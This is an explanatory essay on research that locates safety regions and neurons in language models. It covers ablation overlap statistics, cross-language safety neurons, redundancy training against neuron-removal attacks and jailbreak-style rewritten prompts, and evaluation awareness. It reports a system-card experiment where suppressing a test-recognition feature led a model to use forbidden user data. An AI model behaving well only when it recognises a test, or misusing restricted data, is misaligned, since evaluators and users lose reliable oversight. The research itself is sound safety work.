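Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or instructions for violence. To find the parts of a model responsible for these refusals, researchers usually remove selected components and test the model on a set of harmful prompts. If the model then refuses far fewer of the prompts, while removing the same number of random components makes little difference, they conclude that the selected components are the model's safety mechanism.

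The evidence here comes from particular prompts, so the conclusion about the model holds only if the same components matter for harmful requests on other topics, in other languages and outside tests. Calling them "the" mechanism also assumes that no other components could produce the refusals.

Developers often train a finished model further to adapt it to a task like medical advice, and this can weaken its refusals. One proposed remedy is to freeze the safety region, a set of weights, neurons or layers said to carry the model's safety behaviour, so that further training can't change it. Freezing this region makes sense only if the region found on test prompts is also the one that matters later.

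### Do different prompts lead to the same region?

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods of finding a safety region. They argue that a real region would be a property of the model, so any suitable set of harmful prompts should lead to the same one. They ran three of the methods on ten sets of prompts each, made up of the original paper's set and nine samples from a large public collection. Every set covered many types of harm. They then calculated

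overlap = number of components in all ten regions / number of components in at least one

The first method can use either of two scores. One is Wanda, and the other, SNIP, uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a weight were zero. These are the ranges across models and settings:

| Method | Selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without parts used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
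| SNIP score | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda score | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small trained add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The 0.01 overlap comes from one model, Mistral-7B. NLSR's other two results were 0.39 and 0.45. Most of these overlaps are far above chance. If each set of prompts had selected a random 1% of the weights, almost no weight would be in all ten regions.

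For the last column, Li and colleagues removed every component that the same method also selected on harmless requests. Suppose 60 components are in all ten regions and 100 are in at least one, for an overlap of 0.6. If 50 of the 60 were also selected on harmless requests, removing them leaves 10 shared components out of a total of 50, for an overlap of 0.2. Much of what the regions had in common was therefore not specific to safety. This is plausible, since a model has to process a request's meaning before it can classify it as harmful.

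The overlap can also appear to have stabilized when it hasn't. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of the nine samples from the public collection lowered the overlap of the safety-specific parts by only 3.3%. When Li and colleagues added the original paper's prompts last instead, the overlap fell by 23.7%. The nine samples had almost the same mix of topics, which differed slightly from that of the original prompts.

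They then tried sets of prompts that each covered one type of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or human trafficking. With SNIP and Wanda, sets closer in meaning led to regions that overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results come from five types of harm, which form only ten pairs, and several of the SNIP correlations could be due to chance.

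The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. Its first stage finds roughly where the model's internal values begin to differ between harmful and harmless requests, and this gave similar results on all ten sets of prompts. The second stage is meant to locate the run's exact edges by changing the strength of the layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published counts. They used their own method to detect refusals because the original code wasn't available, and this may explain some of the mismatch. But their results also differed across three sets of questions, all scored with that same method. For Llama 2, the results gave four different upper edges, between layers 16 and 29.

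Low overlap between the regions found on cybercrime and drug requests doesn't prove that a model refuses them in different ways, as the copying experiments showed for circuits. Li and colleagues present their results as evidence about how consistent the methods are, not as evidence that the regions have no effect. A more direct test would remove the region found on one type of harm and measure refusals on another.

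### Why two datasets agree more than ten

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *NeST*. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then selected the neurons to which the probes gave unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the neurons selected with two different sets of harmful prompts overlapped by 90.2% on average.

This figure compares two regions, while Li and colleagues' figures compare ten. Suppose a share c of every region is a fixed core, and the rest is different every time. For n regions of equal size,

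overlap = c / [c + n(1 − c)]

The core counts once however many regions there are, but each new region adds more components that the others lack. This gives:

| Share of each region in the core | Overlap of two regions | Overlap of ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 65% | 0.48 | 0.16 |

By this calculation, a 90% overlap between two regions corresponds to about 0.65 among ten, which is within the range Li and colleagues found before removing the parts used for ordinary tasks. Their lowest SNIP result, 0.28, is roughly what we would expect if nearly 80% of each region were fixed.

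The conversion is only rough, because regions also share some components outside the core. If there were no fixed core, and each set of prompts selected each component in a pool with a probability of 90%, two regions would still overlap by 0.82 (0.81/0.99), but ten would overlap by only 0.35. The overlap between two regions therefore can't show whether a core exists.

The difference in statistics probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. NeST's probes compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so its neurons may be more like the safety-specific parts of Li and colleagues' regions, where most overlaps were between 0.14 and 0.37. An overlap of 0.65 would be much higher. But Behrouzi and colleagues kept the harmless prompts and the probe settings the same when they changed the harmful prompts. When they changed only the random seed used to train the probe, the average overlap was lower,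 at 76.8%, or about 0.40 by the formula for ten seeds. Someone who repeated the search with new prompts and a new seed would probably find less than 90% agreement.

The signals a probe picks out don't necessarily cause the behaviour. Behrouzi and colleagues trained only the selected neurons to make the model refuse harmful requests, and this cut the average success rate of disguised harmful requests from 44.5% to 1.1%. Training these neurons is evidently a good way to add refusals, but the result doesn't show that the original model's refusals depended on them.

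### Safety neurons in other languages

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons separately in English and several other languages, including Chinese, Thai, Bengali and Nepali. For each language, they selected the attention neurons whose removal most changed the model's internal output on harmful prompts. They then discarded the neurons that were also important on ordinary prompts, which were more than 90% of those selected.

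They then removed either all of a language's safety neurons or only those it shared with English. The table gives the rise in the share of harmful requests that the model answered, in percentage points:

| Model and test | Random neurons | Neurons shared with English | All of a language's safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 0.3 | 9.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 1.0 | 11.9 | 32.6 |
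| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 0.0 | 6.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 1.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusals in other languages rely heavily on neurons shared with English. Removing the shared neurons clearly does more damage than removing random ones. But its effect is only about 16% to 37% of the effect of removing the full set, and it is smallest in Llama. (The last column also includes English in the average, so the comparison is approximate.)

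The shared neurons are a smaller group, so we should expect a smaller effect, and the remaining neurons may compensate for them as backup heads do. Either way, a developer who found the safety neurons in English and froze them would leave unfrozen many that affect refusals in Bengali or Thai.

### One mechanism for different kinds of harm?

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether components found on one type of harm matter for others. They studied the opposite of refusal, which is writing a harmful answer once something has bypassed the model's safeguards. They looked for weights that support such answers but aren't important for ordinary tasks, and set those weights to zero.

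Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the model couldn't refuse. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, with the largest drop in instruction following. Orgad and colleagues then found the weights using one type of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out prompts that belonged to both. Removing the weights found on malware prompts also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pairing gave a similar result.

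This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high overlap would be. The overlap between types of harm was also substantial, while the overlap with weights for answering trivia questions was close to zero. Neither the next-highest-scoring weights nor random weights of similar size had the same effect.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights can't produce anything useful. They don't claim that the weights hold the model's knowledge of harmful subjects. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and a little training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The altered models also refused more harmless questions, including ones about personal finance.

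These results are compatible with Li and colleagues'. Producing a harmful answer and refusing to are different behaviours, and Orgad and colleagues found that they depend on largely separate weights. A model could have one shared mechanism for writing harmful text and several partly separate ones for refusing.

### Training a model to have spare safety neurons

If refusals depend on a few neurons, a developer could try to make them depend on more. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, train a model to refuse harmful requests while gradually switching off the neurons that seem most important for refusals. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of them. They then switch the original neurons back on, so that the model should have both the old and new means of refusing.

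They tested four models against an attack that removes safety neurons, which chose its neurons afresh for each model. The score ranges from 0, for a refusal or useless answer, to 1, for a detailed harmful answer. They also tried harmful requests rewritten in ten styles, such as role play or false claims of authority, without removing any neurons. The last two columns give the average percentage of these that the models answered:

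| Model | Harm score after removal, original | Harm score after removal, trained | Rewritten requests answered, original | Rewritten requests answered, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68.8% | 27.2% |

Switching off the safety neurons during training seems to matter, because on Gemma the same training lowered the harm score only to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off. When the attack removed three times as many neurons from the trained models, their scores rose, but only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

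The training included none of the ten rewritten styles, so they are new kinds of prompt. But the improvement on them might not be due to redundancy. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report the comparison with ordinary safety training only for the neuron-removal attack, so more practice at refusing could explain part of the improvement on rewritten requests.

They also tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained with a defence called Circuit Breaker. It answered only 16.1% of the rewritten requests, slightly fewer than their own model did. But when a second neuron-removal attack targeted it, its harm score was 0.79, almost as high as the original model's 0.84. A model can therefore resist unfamiliar wording while still depending on a few neurons.

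In the terms of the insurance hypothesis, this training adds functional redundancy but may not add response diversity. The new neurons learn to trigger refusals of the same kinds of request as the old ones, so both groups could stay inactive on the same unfamiliar request. One could test this by finding harmful prompts that the original model answers because its safety neurons stay inactive, and checking whether the new neurons respond to them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also say they don't directly measure how widely the safety behaviour has spread, and their evidence is that removing neurons does less damage.

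The trained models didn't become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Gemma's refusal rate on these requests rose from 2% to 4%, and the other three models' rates stayed the same or fell. The test had only 100 prompts, though, and the training had included 150 other prompts from the same collection.

### When the model recognises the test

Test prompts may also differ from real requests in a way the model can detect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes could reliably distinguish test prompts from realistic ones using a model's activations, and that models may easily identify existing deception tests as artificial. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, so researchers have tried suppressing the internal signals of recognition to see whether it does.

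The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on its tests of that model, describes such an experiment. During training, an internal feature that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on prompts designed to elicit misconduct. Anthropic suppressed this and related features while an automated auditor tested the model in invented scenarios. In one, the model was under pressure to improve another AI system and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

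Overall, suppressing the features increased misconduct, though never above the level of the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that it also made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test. Anthropic points out that the increase in misconduct doesn't require deliberate deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

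Suppressing a feature is an artificial change, so Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour when nothing was suppressed. It had an earlier version of the model answer each of 100 tempting prompts ten times. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but they explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

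The experiment also doesn't show exactly what would happen in real use. A feature for suspicious content may be active when a real user asks about a fraudulent email, and suppressing it could remove caution the model would normally show. The altered model would then behave worse than the ordinary model does in real use.

Evaluators have treated test recognition as a serious problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising tests. According to the system card, as quoted by software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often identified them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment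 for a similar reason.

The effect may still be small in some models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

Even a moderate effect could change which components seem important. Suppose component H responds to harmful requests, and component T makes the model more cautious when a prompt looks like a test. These are invented refusal rates for equally harmful requests:

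| | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 98% | 80% |
| Without T | 80% | 80% |
| Without H | 90% | 20% |

In tests, removing T causes a drop of 18 percentage points and removing H causes a drop of 8, so T looks like the more important safety component. In real use, removing T has no effect, while removing H causes a drop of 60 points. During tests, the caution T produces makes up for the loss of H, much as the sea stars made whelks look unimportant.

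To correct this, an experimenter would need prompts that the model processes as real, perhaps based on records of actual use, and would have to check that signals of test recognition were as weak on them as in ordinary conversations. Adding more test prompts wouldn't help if the model recognised them all. The reweighting rule wouldn't help either, because the measurement would include no real use to reweight.

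### How much can a researcher claim?

A claim about a safety mechanism can be modest or very ambitious. In the following table, the claims become stronger from top to bottom:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Removing these components reduced refusals on these prompts. | An ablation experiment, a comparison with random components, and separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests |
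| They matter for this kind of request. | The same effect on new prompts from other sources, and similar components when the search is repeated |
| They matter for many kinds of harmful request. | Components found on some harms, phrasings and languages, then removed and tested on others, with a result for each |
| They are the model's safety mechanism. | Evidence that the components are sufficient as well as necessary, and that no others can take over |
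| They work the same way in real use. | Ablations on realistic inputs that the model doesn't treat as tests |
| The model will refuse harmful requests as long as they are intact. | Proof, or very strong evidence, for every kind of harmful request the model could receive |

A study that uses one set of prompts can support only the first claim. Li and colleagues' results make the second claim doubtful for several current methods, at least as a claim about an exact list of components. Orgad and colleagues provide the kind of evidence the third claim needs, but for harmful answers instead of refusals. Zhang and colleagues' results support a limited version of the third claim, in which only some neurons matter across languages.

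The fourth claim is hard to support because refusing uses much of the model's general ability to understand and write language. A researcher could add the other components needed to reproduce the refusals, as in a circuit search, but the resulting set might no longer be specific to safety. It is easier to test whether the components are necessary for refusals on a stated range of prompts, and this narrower claim may be enough for deciding which components to protect.

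Even a complete understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough for the fifth claim, as Anthropic acknowledges. It says researchers also need to see the model act in fully realistic situations like the most serious ones in which people will use it. Its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment also left out images and non-English conversations.

A developer relies on the sixth claim when freezing a safety region and assuming that the model will stay safe. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing preserved refusals during further training and another in which training undermined them despite the freezing. Freezing a component fixes its weights, but other components can still change its input and what happens to its output.

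Testing can set an upper limit on the estimated failure rate, but it can't show that there are no failures. By the earlier rule for small samples, a model that refuses all of 3,000 independent harmful requests could still fail on up to about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. People who want harmful answers will keep rewording their requests until one succeeds, so failures may be much more common in real use than in the test.
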